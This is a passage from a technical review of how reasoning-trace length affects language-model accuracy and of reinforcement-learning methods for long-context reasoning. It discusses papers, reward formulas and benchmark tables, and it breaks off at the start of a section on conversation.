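One way to remove the effect of problem difficulty is to give the same problems to models trained to write different amounts. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did this by training each of three models, with 1.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, several times by reinforcement learning, varying the pressure to keep responses short.

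Accuracy usually rose with average response length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best length-penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, two of the three models kept improving up to the longest responses, so the best length depends on the problem.

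The team ran each problem 16 or 64 times. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where average accuracy fell. A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen.

| | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, runs with the right answer | 100% | 60% |
| Problem 2, runs with the right answer | 30% | 60% |
| Average accuracy | 65% | 60% |
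| Problems where the most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In this example, the longer responses solve both problems more than half the time, but less reliably than the shorter ones solve problem 1. Nohara and colleagues measured how much answers varied between runs by taking the average share of runs that did not give the most common answer. This share rose at long lengths. If old reasoning consistently pushed the models toward particular wrong answers, the most common answer should have become less accurate too.

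The study controls for difficulty but doesn't isolate length, because the versions were trained differently. A penalty on length may change how a model reasons as well as how much it writes.

### Traces that don't finish

A trace that is cut off before it finishes gives no answer, which lowers accuracy and could add to the scatter. Nohara and colleagues tested this on their 1.5-billion-parameter model by raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy still fell at the longest lengths, and they concluded that cut-off responses weren't the main cause.

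However, most responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000, so the check rules out only responses that needed a slightly higher limit. Some responses might never have ended, however high the limit.

Small models sometimes fail to stop reasoning. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) report in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that, on some prompts, the 4-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 never produced the marker that ends the reasoning trace. They ran these models for comparison with their own coding model. Without a limit, benchmark scores were near zero, so the team forced every thinking model to stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens.

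Kojic and colleagues suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger ones stopped much more reliably. They also had the models always choose the most likely next token, which can encourage repetition. But that setting can't fully explain the failures to stop, because small Qwen3.5 models often fail to finish with the developer's recommended settings too.

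The evidence comes from *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (Mia and Amini, 2026), whose experiments used those settings with a limit of 34,000 tokens. MATH-Dev is the paper's set of 200 competition problems, and the AIME results cover 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. Most of the overall scores can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Test | Reached the limit | Correct if finished | Correct overall |
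|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | MATH-Dev | 32.0% | 97.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | AIME | 86.7% | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MATH-Dev | 3.0% | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | AIME | 46.7% | 96.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH-Dev | 3.0% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AIME | 31.7% | 97.6% | 66.7% |

Unfinished responses account for nearly all the failures in four of the six rows and most of the failures in the other two. The models might still have got many of those problems wrong with more room, because the problems they did finish were probably easier. But anyone who looked only at the overall scores could easily mistake the unfinished responses for reasoning errors.

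### Abandoning a right answer

Second-guessing clearly happens, but the best-documented cases come from researchers forcing a model to continue. In *The Markovian Thinker*, repeated "Wait" prompts lengthened traces and lowered accuracy. In one example, a model reached the correct answer well before its limit. The researchers removed the ending, added "Wait" and let it continue. The model gave the same answer after the first two restarts, but after the third it reopened parts of the problem it had already settled and ended with a wrong answer.

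This treatment lowered small models' scores the most. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 29.3% to 24.6% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 54.4% to 50.1%, while a 14-billion-parameter model's rose slightly, from 68.9% to 70.2%. All three were R1-Distill models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

These results don't show how often models abandon right answers when nobody interferes, or that the earlier text was harmful. In the worked example, the earlier text contained the right answer, and the prompt to doubt it led the model to abandon it.

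### Longer explanations of clinical notes

The link between length and lower accuracy also appears in comparisons of answers to the same question with and without reasoning. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model answered one prompt that asked only for the answer and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning first.

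The step-by-step prompt lowered the scores of 82 models (86.3%). Stronger models generally lost less, with drops of 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes a reasoning trace with either prompt, so its result probably shows the effect of asking for extra reasoning rather than the effect of reasoning versus not reasoning.

For GPT-4o and three other models without a thinking mode, the team then sorted each task's questions into ten groups by the length of the written reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, the relative loss from it grew from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 5% to 22% for MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model.

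Scores with the direct prompt fell much less across the same groups, so the longer explanations can't have done worse only because the questions were harder in general. But a question can be easy to answer directly and hard to explain, and a model may write more because it has trouble with the question. To show that length caused the lower scores, the researchers would have had to vary the length of the reasoning on the same question.

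Other results suggest that the content of the explanations matters. Wu and colleagues found smaller losses when the reasoning covered more of the medical concepts in the source text. Explanations that led to wrong answers contained unusually many numbers, units and medical abbreviations that weren't in the source. These are also correlations, but they are more consistent with the model straying from the source than with it merely having too much text in its context.

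Wrong text in a trace can mislead a model, as Mouseli and Moayedi's swapped traces misled Qwen3-8B. But that doesn't show that a correct trace becomes harmful when it gets long.

### The same thinking in short windows

A more direct test is to let a model think for just as long but delete its older reasoning as it goes. If old text does much harm, deleting it should raise the score. *The Markovian Thinker* tests this with a method called Delethink, which usually works as follows:

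1. The model reads the problem and writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. If it hasn't finished, the software starts a new context with the problem, the first 100 tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the latest 4,000.
3. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the software repeats the reset.

After five rounds, the model has written up to 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens, but its context has never held much more than 8,000. Keeping the context short also saves computation, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length. The researchers estimated that training a small model to think for 96,000 tokens on average would take one H100 GPU 27 months with a single window and 7 months with short ones.

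With a limit of 24,000 tokens and no training for the new format, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored about the same in one long window as in short ones. Keeping more of its earlier reasoning in the long window did no visible harm.

Short windows did better in another comparison, especially on mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent, again without extra training.

| Model | Window | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
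|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | One long | 29.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 19.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Short | 37.2 | 29.5 | 34.6 | 19.9 |
| R1-Distill 7B | One long | 54.4 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 37.9 |
| R1-Distill 7B | Short | 64.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| R1-Distill 14B | One long | 68.9 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| R1-Distill 14B | Short | 71.8 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

The gains may come from longer thinking rather than a cleaner context. The long-window runs had a limit of 32,000 tokens, the recommended maximum for these models. In tests with limits of up to 128,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving on AIME with short windows, while its score in a single window leveled off at about 32,000 tokens.

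The researchers suggest that a model in a short window keeps reasoning because it seems to have plenty of room left, which they call the "infinite budget illusion". In one test, they switched a model trained to reason for up to 24,000 tokens in a single window to windows of 8,000. Its score on AIME 2025 rose by nearly four points as it reasoned past its old limit. Windows of 16,000 tokens helped less. Removing harmful earlier text from the model's context might produce the same gain, so this comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

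With windows of only 2,000 tokens, R1-Distill models rarely finished, so a model can fail to stop even without a long context.

Larger models gained little from deletion. With windows of 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b almost matched its single-window scores, and Qwen3-30B matched or slightly exceeded its own. On GPQA-Diamond, the most common answer from gpt-oss-120b was right on 161 questions with short windows and 159 with a long one. The most common answer from Qwen3-30B was right on 138 in both cases.

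Equal scores don't rule out some harm from a long trace, because deleting text can remove useful results along with distracting ones. For example, both models did worse on large 14-by-14 crosswords with short windows, where a reset could delete words they had already found. Qwen3-30B also did better on mathematics and code when each new window kept more of the previous reasoning.

### Carrying a summary forward

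A model that carries forward a summary instead of its latest tokens can keep an important early result without keeping everything written since. *InftyThink* (2025) trains models to do this by imitation. The researchers cut long reasoning traces into segments and had Llama-3.3-70B summarize each one. The trained model reasons for a while, writes a summary, and continues from it.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, added reinforcement learning so that a model could learn when to summarize and what to keep. In each round, the model sees only the question and its latest summary. All rounds share one reward, so a summary early in the process earns credit if it leads to a correct final answer. The team also designed a bonus for efficiency, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

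1 − ((n − 1) / φ)²,

where n is the number of rounds used and φ is the maximum allowed. With a maximum of five, a correct answer would earn 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. A wrong answer earns nothing, so the model can't profit by stopping early with a guess.

The method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 21%, a gain 9% larger than with ordinary reinforcement learning on long traces. The trained model also reasoned for 32.8% less time on AIME 2025 than with that approach.

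Yan and colleagues say that long traces hurt partly because models lose access to important early information. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the two methods differ in training as well as in what stays in the context, and practice at writing summaries may itself improve reasoning. The experiment is stronger evidence that summaries are a good way to organize long reasoning than that an ordinary long trace is harmful.

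### Making a model forget faster

Mia and Amini reduced the influence of old text without deleting it. In the Qwen3.5 models they studied, one layer in four uses full attention. The others are recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory that gradually fades. The researchers changed only the weights that control how fast this memory fades.

As a simplified example, suppose a recurrent layer keeps a fixed share α of its memory at each token, so αⁿ of an item is left after n tokens. Mia and Amini's edit replaces α with α^κ, so κ = 2 makes the memory fade twice as fast. If α is 0.99, half of an item fades in about 34 tokens instead of 69. In the real models, α changes from token to token and other updates also erase information.

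With κ = 2, traces became 12% to 23% shorter on MATH-Dev and 12% to 19% shorter on MATH-500, which the researchers hadn't used to choose κ. Accuracy didn't clearly fall on either test. The 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.5% to 76.0% on MATH-Dev and by 10 points on MATH-500, mainly because more responses finished. On MATH-500, it completed 79 of the 161 problems it had left unfinished before the edit, but its accuracy on finished responses fell from 97.6% to 94.1%.

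Slower forgetting made traces longer and usually lowered accuracy. With κ = 0.5, the same model scored only 25.0% on MATH-Dev, and the number of traces stuck in loops rose from 13 to 87 out of 200. This could mean that retaining information from old text keeps a model from stopping. But the model was trained with its original rate of forgetting, so changing that rate may disrupt it in other ways.

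A test with a much higher limit, 81,920 tokens, makes it easier to separate the effect on reasoning quality from the effect of running out of tokens. Faster forgetting still shortened traces on MATH-500 by 20% to 24%, but accuracy didn't clearly change. If old text had been seriously damaging the reasoning, weakening the model's memory of it should have improved accuracy even when there was plenty of room to finish. However, the attention layers could still read the whole trace, so some harm may have remained both with and without faster forgetting. Mia and Amini don't claim to know why faster forgetting shortens the traces.

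### Thousands of steps in one trace

On a simple task, very long reasoning can stay accurate. Sinha and colleagues (2025) had models add up the values of a list of words in a single turn. The longest list that GPT-5 totalled correctly at least 80% of the time had 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that had to answer without written reasoning managed six words or fewer, even though some had hundreds of billions of parameters.

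A simple formula shows how accurate each step must be to reach such lengths. As with counting records, if each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting H steps right is p^H. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, set p^H = 0.5 and take logarithms:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

H is about 69 at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore allows about ten times as many steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step can matter a great deal on a long task.

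This test uses an 80% success rate, so ln(0.8) replaces ln(0.5). GPT-5's 2,176 steps correspond to about one mistake in 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's 432 steps to about one in 1,900. A model that reaches six steps makes about one mistake in 27 steps.

These figures are calculated from a formula that assumes accuracy stays constant and models never correct themselves, rather than from measured error rates. A reasoning model can catch a mistake. It can also add numbers in separate groups and combine the totals, so it doesn't have to complete 2,176 steps in order.

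Still, GPT-5 could hardly have reached 2,176 steps if every added stretch of reasoning did serious damage. For this task, writing out the work helped far more than the extra text hurt. But the task is unusually forgiving, because a model that keeps a running total can ignore almost everything else it has written. It couldn't do that with a crossword or a proof that returns to an early result.

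## Can reinforcement learning teach models to reason reliably over long inputs?

Reinforcement learning on long documents makes models better at reasoning over them, and some of the gain carries over to inputs several times longer than those used in training. But it hasn't made models reliable, because they still lose accuracy as inputs grow, and only some lose less than before. The published gains come from models that reason before they answer, so they don't show whether the training would help when models answer without reasoning first.

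### Why practice on short mathematics may not carry over

In a short mathematics problem, everything the model needs is in the question or in what it already knows. To answer a question about a 60,000-token financial report, the model has to find the right figures before it can reason with them.

Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it can do that first step. *LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on RULER, and its score fell from 91.4 at 4,000 tokens to 82.0 at 32,000. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model from the same family, fell only from 96.3 to 92.5. This is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitation.

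Long inputs also make every attempt require more computation. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 questions per training step with eight attempts at each, so the model makes 1,024 attempts per step on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Attention over 64,000 tokens takes about 10,000 times as much computation as attention over a 640-token problem.

The third difficulty is that when the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used the right passage, guessed, or remembered the fact from its original training. A model that found every figure but made an error in the final sum gets no reward.

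### Group-relative policy optimization

Most of this work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going, which costs too much on long inputs. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same question with each other. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

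Suppose the model makes four attempts and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens in the first and last attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. If only one attempt had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right attempt would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a correct attempt gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rarer.

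If all four attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Teams therefore look for questions the model sometimes gets right. Wang and colleagues started with 277,000 questions and kept the 72,000 that a larger model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it discourages the correct steps in a wrong attempt along with the mistakes. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, compared the wording of right and wrong attempts at the same question. The overlap was 45.4 on a 100-point scale for questions about financial reports and 27.7 for competition mathematics, so a wrong attempt at a long-document question probably contains many correct steps.

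Two safeguards limit how much the model can change. The first uses the ratio of each token's probability under the updated model to its probability when the model generated the attempt. Once that ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further does not improve the training objective. The second is a penalty for differing from the starting model, written β × KL, where KL measures how much the updated model's predictions differ from the starting model's.

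As an example, suppose the starting model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, and the new model gives them 90% and 10%. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

Wang and colleagues set β to 0.001, so the penalty for even this large shift would be about 0.0004, which is very small compared with an advantage of 1. The penalty protects skills that the new training doesn't exercise, but it also discourages the model from trying new ways to solve a problem. Xu and colleagues and the *QwenLong-L1.5* team left it out.

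### QwenLong-L1 step by step

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QwenLong-L1*, describe their method as the first reinforcement learning framework for reasoning models on long inputs. They started from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen models. In a preliminary experiment, rewards rose more slowly on long inputs than on short ones, the attempts became less varied, and the model's drift from its starting point came in sudden jumps. The training method is meant to make this process steadier:

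1. The model first learns by imitation from 5,305 worked answers by DeepSeek-R1, about documents of up to 20,000 tokens.
2. Reinforcement learning begins on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, then moves to inputs of 20,000 to 60,000. The whole set has only 1,591 questions.
3. The second phase brings back the hardest questions from the first, those with an average accuracy of zero.
4. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference exactly or if a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, judges the two equivalent.

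A question that the model always fails has no effect in GRPO, but the third step can still help because the first phase changes the model, which may now be able to answer some of those questions. The fourth step uses a judge because an answer such as "$32.4 million" can be right without matching "32.4" exactly. However, the model can also earn a reward for a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

The table gives average scores on seven sets of questions about documents. The trained models are the versions trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

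| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1 |
| QwenLong-L1-32B | 70.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 70.6 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 70.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after imitation only | 68.7 |
| QwenLong-L1-14B | 68.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after imitation only | 65.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.2 |

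The 32-billion-parameter model gained 5.1 points, 3.1 from the imitation stage and only 2.0 from reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points from imitation and 3.3 from reinforcement learning. A version of the 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate 10,000 answers about longer documents scored about 67.1 without any reinforcement learning.

One test question illustrates the gain. The task was to calculate the total cost of issuing $300 million of notes, including the first year's interest. The correct answer is $32.4 million, made up of a $7.5 million discount, $0.9 million in expenses and $24 million in interest. A detail about half-yearly payments led R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to miscalculate the interest. After imitation training, the model repeated its reasoning until it reached its 10,000-token limit. After reinforcement learning, it also got distracted at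 first, but it checked its work and reached the right answer.

Wan and colleagues also counted four behaviors in the reasoning: looking things up in the document, setting subgoals, backtracking and verifying. All four became more common during reinforcement learning as scores rose. They also became more common after imitation, but scores did not rise to match, so a model can evidently produce the phrases of careful reasoning without the benefit.

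These results are weak evidence about long-context degradation, because the average input in the seven sets ranges from about 5,000 to 30,000 tokens and Wan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate scores by length. Wang and colleagues' RULER results provide some of the missing evidence. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 93.6 to 88.9, and QwenLong-L1-32B, the trained model, fell from 91.7 to 86.8. The trained model declined about as much and scored about two points lower at both lengths. It did far better at 128,000 tokens (70.2 against 40.9), but it used a standard method for extending a model's input range at that length, and the table lists no such extension for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

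### Rewarding the right evidence

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, argue that a reward for the answer alone can't teach a model to find evidence. Suppose a model chooses passages before it answers, and p is its probability of choosing one particular passage that it needs. They prove that the learning signal for choosing that passage is at most

p × (1 − p) × δ × q,

where δ is the most that the passage can add to the expected reward, and q is the probability that the model has also chosen the other passages that make this one useful.

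Suppose a question needs four passages, the model chooses each independently 10% of the time, and only a complete set earns a reward of 1. Then q, the chance of choosing the other three passages, is 0.1³, or 0.001, and the signal is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00009. Only one attempt in 10,000 finds all four, so in nearly every group of eight attempts, all eight fail and the model learns nothing from them. An extra reward of 0.25 for each needed passage adds 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0225 to the signal, 250 times the original amount.

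In their method, the model lists the numbers of the passages it will use and then answers. The software gives the list a score F between 0 and 1, which penalizes a missing passage more than an unnecessary one. The total reward is

answer reward + 0.1 × F + 0.9 × answer reward × F.

When the model's list of passages is perfect, a right answer earns a reward of 2 and a wrong one earns 0.1. Most of the bonus for the list requires a right answer, because otherwise the model could collect it by choosing passages well and then ignoring them. When the researchers rewarded only the list, scores on LongBench-v2 rose quickly at first and later fell.

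The comparison with answer-only training is good because both versions start from the same model and train on the same 46,000 questions. On RULER's question-answering tasks, training with the answer reward alone slightly lowered Qwen2.5-14B-1M's average score from 75.2 to 73.2, while training with both the answer and passage rewards raised it to 88.9.

The claim in the paper's title that long-context reinforcement learning "requires" such rewards is too strong. The mathematics shows only that the signal vanishes when a model rarely finds all the evidence, and many models find it more often than that from the start. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) also describes the answer reward as limited guidance on long inputs, but other teams have made large gains using only that reward.

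### LongR

LongRLVR needs training data that marks the right passages. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, avoid this by having the model quote the document in square brackets as it reasons. A second, unchanging model, Qwen3-4B, then measures how much the question and the document help it predict each quotation. If L(s) is its average surprise per token at quotation s on its own, and L(s | x, c) is its surprise when it can also see question x and document c, the reward for the quotation is

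1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s).

If surprise falls from 4 to 0.4, the reward is 0.9. The total reward for an attempt is the sum of 1 for the right format, 2 for a right answer, and the average reward of its quotations. Because the quotation rewards are averaged, the model can't raise its total just by quoting more text.

Irrelevant quotations can receive some reward, because any exact copy becomes easy to predict once the document is visible. In the paper's illustration, an irrelevant common-sense sentence scores 0.38 and the random code that answers the question scores 0.91. To check that the reward doesn't just favor rare text, Yu and colleagues inserted irrelevant names, numerical records and other specific facts into documents. The right evidence scored higher every time, by an average of 0.25 to 0.40. The reward therefore gives the model a preference for good evidence but doesn't rule out bad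 evidence.

The next table shows what each component added for the 8-billion-parameter model on LongBench-v2. The last three columns group the questions by document length.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Overall | Under 32,000 | 32,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 26.6 | 31.5 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Answer reward only | 32.8 | 38.1 | 28.8 | 32.3 |
| Answer reward only, told to quote | 31.8 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 29.6 |
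| LongR, after training at 16,000 tokens | 32.4 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| LongR, after training at 32,000 tokens | 36.2 | 38.8 | 32.7 | 39.1 |
| Alibaba's released model, thinking on | 33.0 | 36.2 | 29.4 | 35.0 |

Telling the model to quote didn't help by itself, but also rewarding useful quotations added 4.4 points. The second training stage added 3.8 points. A simpler reward based on the absolute rather than relative fall in surprise did no better than the answer reward alone (32.4). Using a 32-billion-parameter model to judge quotations gave 36.8, barely better than using the small one. Scores ranged from 35.8 to 37.8 when the finished model was retested with different random seeds, so differences of a point or less mean little.

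The headline gain of 9.6 points is measured against an imitation-trained model that was hardly better than guessing. Compared with the model Alibaba had already released, LongR gained 3.2 points at this size and 4.0 at 4 billion parameters.

### Copying too much

Rewarding a model for quoting is risky because reasoning models already copy a lot from long inputs. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the three-token sequences in a reasoning trace also appear in the prompt. On arithmetic problems buried in other text, this share rose with input length for all seven models they tested. It went from 20.0% at 8,000 tokens to 29.7% at 64,000 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

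Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. On inputs of 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 55% to 64% of the time when less than 40% of its trace consisted of long copied passages, and those traces averaged about 21,000 tokens. Above 40%, accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero, while the traces grew to more than 58,000 tokens. The pattern held among problems with the same number of steps, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. But a model may copy more because it can't find the evidence, so the copying may not be what causes the wrong answers.

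What the model copies seems to matter more than how much. Right answers drew more on the needed passages and less on the rest. Fang and colleagues therefore add a reward for overlap with the key evidence and subtract a penalty for overlap with distractors:

reward = accuracy + α × (overlap with evidence) − β × (overlap with distractors).

(This β is separate from the one in the drift penalty.) Without the second term, a model could earn the bonus by copying everything. On five tests not used in training, three Qwen3.5 models scored up to 4.6 points higher on average than with the accuracy reward alone. The gains were larger on longer inputs, and the traces became shorter, so at least some of their earlier length wasn't helping the models.

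### Harder and more varied questions

Better training questions can also produce gains without any reward for evidence. Wang and colleagues hide the question behind a chain of random codes scattered through about 16,000 tokens of documents. Each code points to the next, and the last leads to the real question. Other chains lead to false questions, so the model has to follow the right chain, then find the facts and answer.

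Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.9 on five sets of document questions before training. It averaged 66.2 after training with ordinary multi-step questions and 72.4 after training with the hidden ones, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on fairly standard questions. Three of the five test sets also come from the same collections as the training questions, which probably helped. On LongBench-v2, which is less similar to the training data, the model gained 5.0 points, compared with 23.5 on the five sets.

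Xu and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 questions from eight kinds of task. In one, the model reads that Alice loves salmon and must work out who enjoys eating fish, so searching for the same word won't work. Another scatters the numbers from a mathematics problem through a long story. Three Qwen3 models, rewarded only for their answers, gained an average of 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points across seven tests.

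They also trained the same models on earlier teams' questions. The QwenLong-L1 set changed the average by +1.7, −0.9 and +2.2 points, and the LoongRL set by +4.6, +2.2 and +2.8. This is the fairest available comparison of training data, and it suggests that more varied data works better. No data set improved scores much on GraphWalks, the link-following test, where the new mixture changed the three scores by +1.1, −1.3 and +1.8. *LongZero* (2026) instead aims to improve long-context reasoning "from zero data".

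*QwenLong-L1.5* trains Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on varied questions in three stages, with inputs of up to 20,000, 60,000 and then 120,000 tokens. To keep training stable, it temporarily ignores failed attempts whenever the model's outputs become too random. The model's score across six tests rose from 61.9 to 71.8, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72.4. Of the 9.9 points gained, 7.7 came in the first stage, with the shortest inputs.

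More than half of that average gain comes from MRCR, which tests retrieval from a long conversation. The MRCR score rose from 51.3 to 83.0, and the training data included retrieval from dialogues. Scores on the other five tests rose by an average of 5.5 points.

### How large are the gains?

The headline figures are hard to compare because each team chose its own tests. The exception is LongBench-v2, which has scores for all six methods in the table. Lengths are in tokens and gains in points.

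| Source and method | Starting model | Longest training input | Longest test input | Headline gain | LongBench-v2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, QwenLong-L1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60,000 | 120,000 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, LoongRL | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | About 16,000 | 128,000 | 21.1 | 7.0 |
| *QwenLong-L1.5* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 120,000 | 128,000 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
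| Chen, Shieh and Bing, LongRLVR | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 64,000 | 128,000 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, data mixture | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64,000 | 130,000 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, LongR | Qwen3-8B after imitation | 32,000 | Over 128,000 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

The LongBench-v2 figure for QwenLong-L1 comes from Wang and colleagues' later test. *QwenLong-L1.5* also reports results on inputs of up to 4 million tokens, but in those tests the model reads the text in chunks and keeps notes, so it never has the whole input in its context.

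On the shared test, most gains are between 5 and 7 points, and LoongRL's advantage largely disappears. However, the studies used different setups. The untrained Qwen3-8B with thinking on scores 33.0 in Yu and colleagues' study, 33.8 in Xu and colleagues', 37.6 in Chen, Shieh and Bing's, and 42.3 in the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues. This 9-point spread is wider than most of the gains, so only differences within one study mean much.

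### Would the gains appear with thinking off?

In all the main results, the trained models write out reasoning, or at least a list of passages, before they answer. Training changes the weights, so it may have improved the attention that a model uses whether thinking is on or off. Or it may only have taught the model to write better traces, in which case the gain would disappear with thinking off.

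In LoongRL's RULER results, the untrained Qwen2.5 models had to complete a sentence with the answer, while the trained ones could first write up to 8,192 tokens. An untrained model prompted to reason before answering might therefore have achieved some of the improvement. This problem doesn't affect *QwenLong-L1.5* or Xu and colleagues' study, because their models could already reason before the training.

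### Inputs longer than those in training

Three of the methods have scores at several input lengths, including some longer than those used in training. The "before" rows for LoongRL show the models before LoongRL training. The other two methods are compared with training on the answer reward alone.

| Model and test | Version | Shorter input | Longer input | Absolute drop | Retention | Errors grew by a factor of |
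|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER, 4,000 and 128,000 | Before | 95.2 | 69.4 | 25.8 | 73% | 6.3 |
| | LoongRL | 95.1 | 76.8 | 18.2 | 81% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RULER, 4,000 and 128,000 | Before | 96.3 | 73.6 | 22.7 | 76% | 7.1 |
| | LoongRL | 97.6 | 79.9 | 17.6 | 82% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, RULER questions, 32,000 and 128,000 | Answer reward | 74.4 | 57.8 | 16.6 | 78% | 1.6 |
| | LongRLVR | 82.5 | 77.0 | 5.5 | 93% | 1.3 |
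| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, RULER questions, 32,000 and 128,000 | Answer reward | 86.3 | 64.2 | 22.1 | 74% | 2.6 |
| | LongRLVR | 95.4 | 83.5 | 11.9 | 88% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, three kinds of RULER task, 64,000 and 128,000 | Answer reward | 55.0 | 54.9 | 0.2 | 100% | 1.0 |
| | LongR | 72.0 | 61.5 | 10.5 | 85% | 1.4 |

Every method raised the score at 128,000 tokens, which is two to eight times the length of its training inputs. LoongRL's gain was close to zero at 4,000 tokens and 6 to 7 points at 128,000, so the training helped mainly where the models had been weak. LongRLVR cut the absolute drop by about half or more. But only the two 7-billion-parameter models improved on all three measures, and the untrained version of one of them had to answer without reasoning.

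By contrast, LongR's gain over the answer reward on RULER shrank from 17 points at 64,000 tokens to less than 7 at 128,000, so its scores were higher but declined more steeply. On LongBench-v2, the 8-billion-parameter version gained most on the longest documents (6.8 points over the answer reward), while the 4-billion-parameter version gained least on them (2.6 points, against 5.4 on the shortest).

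LongRLVR's effect on the decline also depends on the test. On LongReason, a set of reasoning problems spread through long texts, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with the answer reward fell from 74.1 at 32,000 tokens to 71.0 at 128,000. With the passage reward, it fell from 81.2 to 76.1. The passage reward raised scores by 7 points at the shorter length and 5 at the longer one, but it did not reduce the decline. It seems to slow the decline most where finding the evidence is the main difficulty, as in RULER's questions.

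## Can training repair the loss in conversation?

Training can repair much of the loss in conversation, at least for small open models on tasks with checkable answers. Trained models score higher when instructions arrive in pieces. In the studies that report enough scores to check, the loss also shrinks by all three measures. Most of the gain seems to come from learning when to answer and what to rely on, and only a little from longer reasoning.

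### Rewriting a short memory

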